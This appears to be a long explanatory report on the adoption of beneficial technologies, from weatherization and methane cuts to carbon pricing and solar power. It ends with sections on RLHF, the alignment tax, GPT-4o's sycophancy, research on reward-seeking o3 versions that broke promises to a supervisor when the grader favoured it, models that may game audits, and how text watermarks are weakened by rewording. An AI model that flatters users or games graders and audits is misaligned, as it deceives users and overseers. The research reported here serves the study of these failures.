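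To measure the savings, the team compared the energy use of everyone who had been encouraged with that of everyone who hadn't. Comparing improved homes with other homes would have been less reliable, because families who apply may differ from those who don't. If the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average, and its share of improved homes was 5 percentage points higher, each improvement must have cut energy use by about 20%. The measured saving was roughly that size, but the model had predicted a much larger one. The final two rows of the table assume that the improvements last 16 years.

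| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million BTU) | 56 | 17 |
| Savings on bills per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | about 12% | −2.3% |
| Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided | $38 | $201 |

The work that produced these savings cost an average of $4,585 per home. A household saving $232 a year would recover only about $3,700 in 16 years, so it would lose money even with an interest-free loan.

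People sometimes respond to cheaper heating by keeping the house warmer, which uses up part of the savings. Fowlie and colleagues sent surveyors with thermometers to several hundred homes and found no significant difference in temperature. The program's costs weren't unusually high either. The team thinks the most likely explanation is an error in the model. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, and a model that assumes a house is leakier than it is will probably overestimate the savings from sealing it.

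The difficulty of applying seems to explain why so few families accepted free work. Applicants needed utility bills, proof of earnings and social security cards for everyone in the home, and many who applied never got the work because they were ineligible, gave up or were still waiting when the study ended. Some families may also have doubted that the offer was real. Overstated savings and a lack of capital can't explain the low uptake, because the work was free. Applicants had to show the deeds to their homes, so they were mostly not tenants with reluctant landlords, and staff had told most families about the offer in person or by phone.

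The experiment covers poor households in one cold state at a time when gas was cheap. It measures the average for a bundle of improvements, so some individual measures may well pay for themselves. But another study in Wisconsin, which wasn't limited to poor families, found that homes saved only 29% as much gas as engineers had predicted.

It is less clear whether the work was worthwhile for society. Fowlie and colleagues compared the $201 per ton with the government's estimate of $38 in damage per ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the EPA raised its estimate to about $190, which would make the improvements look much less wasteful. The researchers also left out health benefits because they found the government's evidence for them unconvincing. Including those benefits or using the higher damage estimate would strengthen the case for subsidies, but the higher estimate would not give a household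 any more reason to pay for the work.

### Methane that companies could sell

Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas, so a company that stops a leak has more gas to sell. Over a century, a tonne of methane causes about 30 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts emissions from oil, gas and coal operations at 124 million tonnes a year. Existing technology could prevent nearly 85 million tonnes of that. Preventing more than 35 million tonnes would cost nothing overall at average 2025 energy prices, because the captured gas is worth more than the equipment and labor. Companies could find and repair leaks, replace pumps that release gas by design, and capture vapor from storage tanks.

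The Michigan results are a reason to be careful with such estimates, but methane cuts have a better record. Norway banned routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas) in 1971 and began taxing flared and vented gas in 2015. Its oil and gas producers now have the lowest methane emissions per unit of energy in the world. The IEA estimates that methane emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than 90% if every country matched Norway.

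Companies leave methane cuts with "no net cost" unmade for several possible reasons. The term only means that the value of the saved gas covers the cost of the work, and a company with limited money and staff may prefer to drill a new well that earns more. At a remote oil field, gas may be an unwanted by-product with no pipeline to carry it to a buyer. A pipeline operator often doesn't own the gas it transports, so the savings from a repair go to someone else, just as a tenant may get the savings from a landlord's new furnace. Methane is also invisible, so a company that doesn't look for leaks may not know how much gas it is losing. It is unclear how much each of these reasons matters.

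Corporate promises have done little so far to reduce methane emissions. Companies that have committed to near-zero methane emissions now produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, up from less than 20% in 2021. Emissions per unit of production have fallen by about 10% since 2019, but rising production has canceled that out.

Cutting the other 50 million tonnes or so that technology could prevent would cost companies money, so they need a reason to do it other than selling the gas.

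### Ten countries and a cut that costs 30

Suppose ten identical countries can each make an emissions cut that costs 30 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 5 each. The total benefit is 50, so each cut leaves the world 20 better off, but a country that acts alone pays 30 and gets back only 5. If all ten act, each receives 50 and pays 30, for a gain of 20. Any one of them could then stop, which would save it 30 and lose it only 5, raising its gain to 45.

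The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, works out how much countries would do if each considered only itself. Let γ be the damage that one more tonne of emissions does to the whole world and θ a country's share of the world economy. If damage is proportional to the size of the economy, the country should be willing to pay up to

θγ

to avoid a tonne. With γ = $50 and ten equal countries, that is $5. Each country would make cuts that cost less than $5 a tonne and leave the one that costs $30. Real countries differ in size, and Nordhaus calculates that on average they would put a price on carbon equal to about 12% of the best level for the world.

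An agreement among some of the countries might help. In the example with ten countries, seven could agree to act, since each would spend 30 and get back 35. If one left, the other six would only break even and might give up, so leaving wouldn't benefit it. An eighth country would stay out, because it would get 35 without spending anything.

Nordhaus's model is more pessimistic because countries can choose how much to cut. A group that loses a member cuts only somewhat less, so the country that left still gets most of the benefit. Only groups of two or three countries are stable. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the best level.

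No country has to accept a UN climate agreement, and the agreements do not penalize countries that stay out. At the November 2026 talks in Antalya, Turkey, countries failed to agree on a proposed pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

### Carbon capture

Carbon capture works, but it is rarely profitable. In the usual method, a power plant passes its exhaust through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide. Heating the liquid releases the gas, which the operator compresses and pumps deep underground. Companies have removed carbon dioxide from natural gas in much the same way since the 1930s.

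Carbon capture equipment is expensive, and running it can use a fifth of a coal plant's energy, which leaves the owner with less electricity to sell. In the adoption rule, b is close to zero and c is large, so adoption depends almost entirely on p.

A tax gave the operator of Norway's Sleipner gas field a reason to store carbon dioxide instead of releasing it. The gas there contains too much carbon dioxide to be sold untreated, so the operator had to remove it anyway. Norway had taxed offshore emissions since 1991, and in 1996 the operator began pumping about a million tonnes a year under the seabed. The Petra Nova project in Texas relied on a customer instead of a tax. It captured carbon dioxide at a coal plant and sent it to an oil field, where injecting the gas forces out more oil. The capture unit shut down in 2020, when oil prices collapsed, and restarted in 2023.

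The US government now offers a tax credit of up to $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a plant captures and stores. Even so, the world's capture projects can handle only about 50 million tonnes a year, little more than 0.1% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Capture at power and cement plants typically costs an estimated $50 to $120 a tonne. If a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, the adoption gap is large, but if it does $38, most plants are right not to capture carbon because doing so would cost more than the damage it prevents.

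### Why the ozone treaty was hard to copy

Climate negotiators knew how the Montreal Protocol had overcome free riding, but they were dealing with a much more expensive problem.

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions would cost far more than controlling ozone-depleting chemicals. The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol's controls to cost the United States $21 billion in total. Halving the about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that fossil fuels release each year would cost the world $570 billion a year, at an average of $30 a tonne. Payments to poorer countries also have to be larger. Rich countries had put $2.5 billion into the ozone fund by 2009. In 2024 they agreed to lead an effort to raise $300 billion a year for climate action in developing countries, and many of those countries called it far too little.

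Carbon dioxide also has far more emitters, including power stations, steelworks, cars and home boilers. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and some could profit from selling the substitutes, whereas a coal-mining company has no comparable substitute to sell. The number of countries is less of an obstacle, at least for methane, since ten countries produce around 70% of fossil-fuel methane.

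The size of the problem also weakens the threat of trade limits. A ban on all goods whose production emits carbon would cover most trade, so outsiders might not believe that members would impose it.

Finally, countries gain less from cutting greenhouse gas emissions alone than from protecting the ozone layer alone. The EPA estimated that acting alone on ozone would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the costs. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Sunstein cited estimates that the United States would bear about $325 billion in costs and gain about $12 billion in benefits, even with the other members taking part.

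Those estimates are old, and the conclusion depends on the damage per tonne. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy. By Nordhaus's formula, it should pay up to $12.50 to avoid emitting a tonne that does $50 of damage worldwide, but nearly $48 if the damage is $190. At the higher figure, the largest economies have selfish reasons to cut emissions quite a lot, though still much less than would be best for everyone.

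### Carbon prices

A *carbon price* makes emitters pay for some of the damage they do to others. A government can tax each tonne or issue a limited number of permits that companies can trade. Either way, a company that faces a price of $21 a tonne should make every cut that costs it less than that and leave the rest. In the adoption rule, the price turns part of e into p.

Governments have 87 direct carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about twice what it was a decade ago. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026) reports that India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have recently started new schemes.

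Averaged over all emissions, including those with no price, the $21 price comes to about $6 a tonne. This matches Nordhaus's prediction that selfish countries would set a price of about 12% of the damage a tonne does, if that damage is $50. The match may be a coincidence, since governments also use subsidies and regulations, and the prediction would be about $23 if the damage were $190.

Governments can also abandon a carbon price. Canada ended its federal charge on fuel in April 2025. This was the main reason worldwide carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

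### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

Nordhaus proposes a *climate club*, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne. They would also put a tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members.

In the example with ten countries, refusing to make the cut saves a country 25. Suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 6. With four members, the tariffs cost the outsider 24, so it stays out. With five, they cost it 30, so it joins, which gives the remaining countries more reason to follow. Nordhaus calculates that fairly low tariffs would persuade most countries to join at carbon prices up to about $50. His model assumes that countries pursue their own economic interest, so it leaves out politicians who would rather retaliate than join.

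No such club exists. The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which China, Brazil and the EU founded in November 2025, sounds similar. It has grown to 13 members, according to *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. But its members cooperate on technical matters such as measuring emissions, and it calls itself "voluntary and collaborative". It imposes no tariffs on outsiders, so countries lose nothing by staying out.

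The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making certain imports, is the closest thing to a penalty. European steelmakers need permits for their emissions, while foreign ones may pay nothing, so production could move abroad without reducing emissions. The EU used to prevent this by giving its own companies many free permits. It is now replacing those permits with the border charge, which took full legal effect in January 2026 and will reach its full rate in 2034.

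Importers of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity must buy a certificate for each tonne of emissions. The price follows the EU's permit auctions. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, and Finnish Customs' *The second quarterly price of CBAM certificates for 2026 has been published* (2026) gives €75.28 for the second. Certificates go on sale in February 2027. At the full rate, a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would cost an importer about €150 in certificates.

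The EU subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home from its carbon border charge. Haas (2026) notes in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the rules explicitly include Turkey's planned permit scheme. The deduction gives other governments a selfish reason to price carbon, because they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. The new schemes in India and elsewhere fit that explanation, though these countries may have had other reasons.

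The charge is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff because it applies only to the emissions in a few kinds of goods. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that Chinese exporters would owe about €1.4 billion a year at the full rate. Higher prices in Europe would offset some of this, leaving a net cost of €935 million. But the flat steel that China sells to the EU under the scheme is only 0.8% of the country's output. If China sent its cleanest products to Europe and sold the rest elsewhere, its exporters would make a net gain of €147 million, and its factories could emit as much as before.

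On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators agreed to extend the carbon border charge to 417 more products that contain a lot of steel or aluminum, starting in 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal still needs formal approval, and it allows temporary exemptions if unforeseen circumstances would harm the EU's market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Importers may lobby for these exemptions whenever prices rise. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports that Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from January 2027.

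### How solar power became cheap

Solar power spread around the world without a climate club or a global carbon price, largely because it became cheap. The inflation-adjusted cost of making a solar panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). By the mid-2020s, panels sold for around 10 cents per watt.

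The researchers built a formula for the cost of a panel and worked out how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost up to 2012. The largest contribution, almost a quarter, came from turning more of the sunlight into electricity. Typical efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, so the same area of glass and silicon produced nearly twice as much power. Manufacturers also used thinner silicon and wasted less of it, and the price of silicon fell.

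Factories became much larger too. In the model, the cost of labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment for each unit of output is proportional to

K^−0.27

where K is the number of panels a factory makes in a year. A typical factory made about 17,000 panels in 1980 and 3.35 million in 2012. That is a 195-fold increase, which on its own would cut these costs by about 76%.

Companies built those factories because they had customers, and for years most of them needed subsidies. Some governments guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity, while others required power companies to buy a certain share from renewable sources. Jessika Trancik, one of the researchers, told MIT News about 60% of the fall in cost came from policies that expanded the market, and roughly 30% from government-funded research.

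The 60% figure is a rough estimate. It counts research that companies paid for themselves, on the assumption that they did it because the market was growing. Some of that research might have happened anyway, and nobody can observe what solar panels would have cost without subsidies. Still, the largest factories would have made little sense without a large market, and few people would have bought panels at 1990s prices to save money.

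The early subsidies benefited later buyers everywhere, who got cheaper panels whether or not their own governments had helped to pay. In the adoption rule, c fell as n rose, until many buyers wanted solar power for its own sake. The subsidies could then shrink without adoption falling back to its starting level.

Carbon capture is harder to push past a tipping point in this way. Factories make solar panels by the million, but engineers have to adapt capture equipment to each plant, so there are fewer chances to learn and less to gain from mass production. Even very cheap equipment would use energy and leave the owner with nothing extra to sell, so most owners would need a subsidy or a carbon price for as long as they ran it.

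## Training chatbots on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known alignment technique for chatbots, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Companies adopted it without the subsidies that solar power needed, because customers liked the resulting chatbots.

### How it works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This stage, *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked the base model GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it replied with more story assignments. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models also repeat the false and toxic material in their training data.

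Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. (Developers now often use millions of examples, some of them written by other models.)

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The scores imply a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

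1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, a person should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changed the assistant to increase

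r − β ln(q/q₀)

where q is the probability that the assistant gives that answer and q₀ is the probability before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 points. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned from the kinds of answers people ranked. Without it, the assistant could drift toward strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

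The reward model was only roughly accurate, even on ordinary answers. It correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments weren't used to train it. It could hardly have done much better, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### What OpenAI gained and lost

The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behavior. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's. A second group of contractors, who hadn't supplied training data, had similar preferences.

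Training the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the alignment step added less than 2%. Contractors' pay and experimental runs cost extra, but the total was still a fraction of the cost of pretraining. In the adoption rule, b was much larger than c even with n and p at zero.

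InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 at first on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and warned that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." (Leike, who later divided the tax into three kinds, was one of the project's leaders.) They reduced the tax by continuing to train the model on pretraining text during the last stage. Its common-sense score then rose above GPT-3's, but its reading comprehension and translation scores still lagged. Increasing β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

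InstructGPT was easy to adopt partly because customers had to give up so little to use it. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. The finished model usually followed users' instructions, and when they asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did.

### How large is the tax now?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so the reward no longer has to come from people's preferences. Adding safety training afterwards can be expensive.

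In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had raised its average score on three hard math and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. The team then trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals. When the refusals were terse, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average test score fell to 32.5%, below its level before reasoning training. When the examples included long reasoning before each refusal, the score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully. The averages are less precise than they look because one of the three tests has only 30 questions, but the large loss from terse refusals appeared on all three.

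Some of this loss seems to come from the wording of the examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on text written by other models or by people pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. Training on terse refusals cut their 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rephrased the same examples in its own words, the average fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for the terse refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having the model generate its own safety examples. Still, a loss of nine points is a lot for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

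Ordinary chat models seem to lose less performance. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a standard set of human preferences about harmlessness. Average scores on five general tests fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained on a selected 5% of the data, the losses were only 0.9 and 0.1 points. In choosing that 5%, they avoided pairs of answers in which one was much longer or the model already strongly favored one.

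But a random 5% also cut Llama's loss to 1.1 points, so most of the reduction came from training on less data. Careful selection had more effect on what the model learned, raising the share of pairs in which Llama rated the preferred answer as more likely from 45% to 56%, compared with 52% for the random sample. Guessing would get 50%, so these losses came with fairly weak alignment.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the conflict from the training itself. Each training step moves a model's parameters in some direction. Let s be the direction that improves safety and g the one that improves reasoning. If s·g is negative, the safety step would undo some reasoning, so the method replaces s with

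s − (s·g / g·g) g

For example, if s = (−1, 2) and g = (1, 0), the new step is (0, 2), which leaves out the part of s that pointed against g. Safety training also included reasoning problems. Average scores for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Those scores don't measure wrongful refusals, which customers would notice even if the model reasoned as well as before. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless test prompts before the safety training and 47.7% after it. Judging by its safety scores, this was the same version that had kept its reasoning ability. Extra training on harmless requests reduced wrongful refusals to 22.3%. The test prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower.

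An average can also hide a severe loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model mainly to favor long analytical answers about company filings. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting facts, 3.5 at writing structured commands and 30 at sorting questions into five categories, which called for a one-label reply. Yuan also found an apparent loss that came from the scoring method. Partway through training, about 99% of the model's extraction answers were right, but exact matching scored it at 62% because many answers had section numbers in a different format.

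*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods for shrinking the tax still leave a slight loss, while another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds no reason to assume that a loss is unavoidable. The largest measured losses probably overstate the loss a big developer would see, because they come from adding a narrow set of refusals to a finished model, whereas a developer can mix safety examples with other training. None of these studies measures the tax the way Leike preferred, as the extra computing needed to restore the lost score.

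### The argument that alignment pays for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from the software company AE Studio, uses RLHF as its main example. It argues that the leading developers all use RLHF probably because they need it to compete, not because they fear a catastrophe. It also cites a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that alignment training made large models more capable and reduced capability only in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. AE Studio doubts that RLHF will work for much more advanced systems. It hopes researchers will find other techniques that prevent disaster and also improve performance so much that no company can compete without them.

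Size alone doesn't remove the tax, since the model that lost 31 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment had 32 billion parameters. Anthropic trained its models to be helpful as well as harmless, which may explain much of the difference.

One reader of the essay objected that it compares the wrong models. GPT-4 after RLHF is far more useful than the base model, but a company could also run RLHF with raters who care only about helpfulness. Compared with that model, one that also learned to refuse harmful requests probably carries an alignment tax, because some customers don't get what they asked for. AE Studio replied that RLHF improves much more than politeness. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because RLHF trains a model to do whatever the raters reward, and helpfulness is the part that sells. RLHF resembles the bundles in Ozment and Schechter's list, but a company can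 keep the helpfulness training and drop the rest.

Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe, extremely powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed that making AI more useful on average doesn't guarantee that the safe system will be no harder to build.

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues more broadly that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Its main evidence comes from Petri, an AI system that uses realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behavior from other models. A separate model scores the results. During 2025, the scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved considerably while the models also became more capable. Rinehart adds that this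 improvement may not continue as capabilities grow.

He makes an exception for xAI, whose models he calls "a different story altogether." But xAI competes in the same market, which is a problem for his explanation. Competition may still help, but the attitudes of a company's leaders and staff, which are part of p in the adoption rule, probably matter too. The improvement also means less if models can learn to do well on tests without behaving better elsewhere.

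### Users liked the flattering version

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

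OpenAI's checks before release mostly supported releasing the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

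OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the release. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when users like the model. This partly supports Rinehart, who thinks companies make AI safer by finding and correcting faults. But this fault was easy to see once millions of people were using the model. The same process would work much less well for a fault that users enjoy and don't recognize, or one that appears only when nobody is checking.

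### Behaving well for the grader

A process called the *grader* scores a model's answers, and the model can learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, such a model looks just like an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

The team, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model cares only about what its developers want, and the second should keep it more often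 if the model is *reward-seeking*.

The researchers ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during training that aimed only at capabilities. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

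The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader, rather than simply making the model dishonest.

The team found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, where the choice was a harmless matter of style. Sensitivity to what users or OpenAI's leaders wanted changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text nearby indicated that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

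These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The results also come from a single training run, which, unlike RLHF, didn't base its scores on people's preferences. But GPT-4o's flattery looks like a related problem, since in both cases training strengthened whatever earned the reward, including behavior the developer didn't want.

More training of the same kind may not help. When a developer penalizes a reward-seeking model for misbehaving, the model may learn only that this grader penalizes this behavior. Training on more diverse tasks could even make reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader works on almost any task. *Physics of RL* reaches that conclusion with a simple mathematical model.

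This also makes the 2025 improvement in Petri's results harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model that recognizes an audit has a strong incentive to behave well during it, so some of the improvement could come from models getting better at predicting which behavior auditors will rate well. Nobody has shown how much of it does, if any. Developers judge techniques largely by tests like these. If the tests overstate how well a cheap technique works, a company will have less reason to pay for a more expensive one.

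## Watermarks for AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which someone with the right secret key can detect. It helps identify machine-written text but doesn't align a model, since a deceptive answer can carry a watermark as easily as an honest one. Customers liked what RLHF did to chatbots, but a watermark gives them almost nothing. Its history shows what can happen when deploying a finished safety technique is a commercial choice. OpenAI had a working watermark by about 2023 but didn't announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, under a new European law. Google had used a similar technique in its Gemini chatbot since 2024.

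### How a watermark works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark acts on this last step.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple watermark. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists look random and change with every token, so readers are unlikely to notice the watermark. A detector with the same key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

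If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and G of a passage's m tokens turn out green, the detector calculates

z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With a threshold of z > 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the text from 50% to 60%.

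| Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens expected with the watermark | z | Share of marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2 | about 2% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4 | about half |
| 900 | 450 | 540 | 6 | about 98% |

Longer texts are easier to detect because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. A text four times as long therefore has twice the z-score.

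Predictable text is much harder to watermark. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible token, so the watermark can't change the choice, and much computer code is nearly as constrained. If the green share rises only from 50% to 52%, an average passage needs 10,000 tokens to reach z = 4.

Editing also weakens the signal disproportionately. If each green list depends on the four tokens before it, a token keeps its mark only when it and those four tokens are unchanged. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the original positions keep their mark, and the average z for a 400-token text falls from 4 to just under 1. Real edits tend to be clustered, which leaves longer stretches intact, but a complete rewording removes the mark.

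### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark in 2022. By August 2024, OpenAI's staff had debated releasing a watermark for about two years, and it had been ready for about a year, according to The Decoder's (2024) summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective. Thurrott's *OpenAI Built Text Watermarking Solution to Detect AI-Generated Content* adds that this required enough text. The figure means little without a false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged everything would catch 100% of AI-written text.

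OpenAI surveyed people twice in April 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2024) quotes. In one survey, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't.

OpenAI confirmed in 2024 that the watermark existed and gave other reasons for holding it back. Search Engine Journal reported that simple paraphrasing didn't defeat the watermark, but translating the text or rewording it with another AI model could. OpenAI also worried about wrongly flagging text, because even a low error rate affects many people when the detector checks millions of passages. And it thought a watermark could stigmatize people who use ChatGPT to write in a language that isn't their own.

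That last concern is serious because a watermark shows that a model chose the words but doesn't show who had the ideas. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it into English, the chatbot chooses every English word, so a detector can't distinguish the essay from one the chatbot came up with itself.

It is hard to tell how much the survey mattered compared with these reasons. OpenAI's later decision offers a clue. When it introduced a watermark in 2026, the main thing that had changed was the law. The watermark still has trouble with rewording and translation, and the company still worries about false positives.

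### Google's test on 20 million answers

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a different method to avoid distorting the model's choices. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), it draws several candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities and scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher-scoring candidate advances. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is suspiciously high.

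Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it gets one of each, and the key determines the winner. The word with the higher score at that spot therefore appears 75% of the time. But "grey" has the higher score in some places and "overcast" in others, so over many sentences each word still appears about half the time. SynthID-Text can also run in a mode that distorts the probabilities somewhat to strengthen the signal.

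Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024 and tested it on real users. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the test covered about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

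Google ran this test itself and published only totals, but with 20 million responses, a large loss of quality would probably have been visible. Nemecek and colleagues also tested the open-source version on two models that anyone can download. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random numbers used to pick the tokens did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and the other's by too little to measure, while the detector did barely better than chance. Watermarking code therefore seems to have little benefit, even though the loss of correctness is small.

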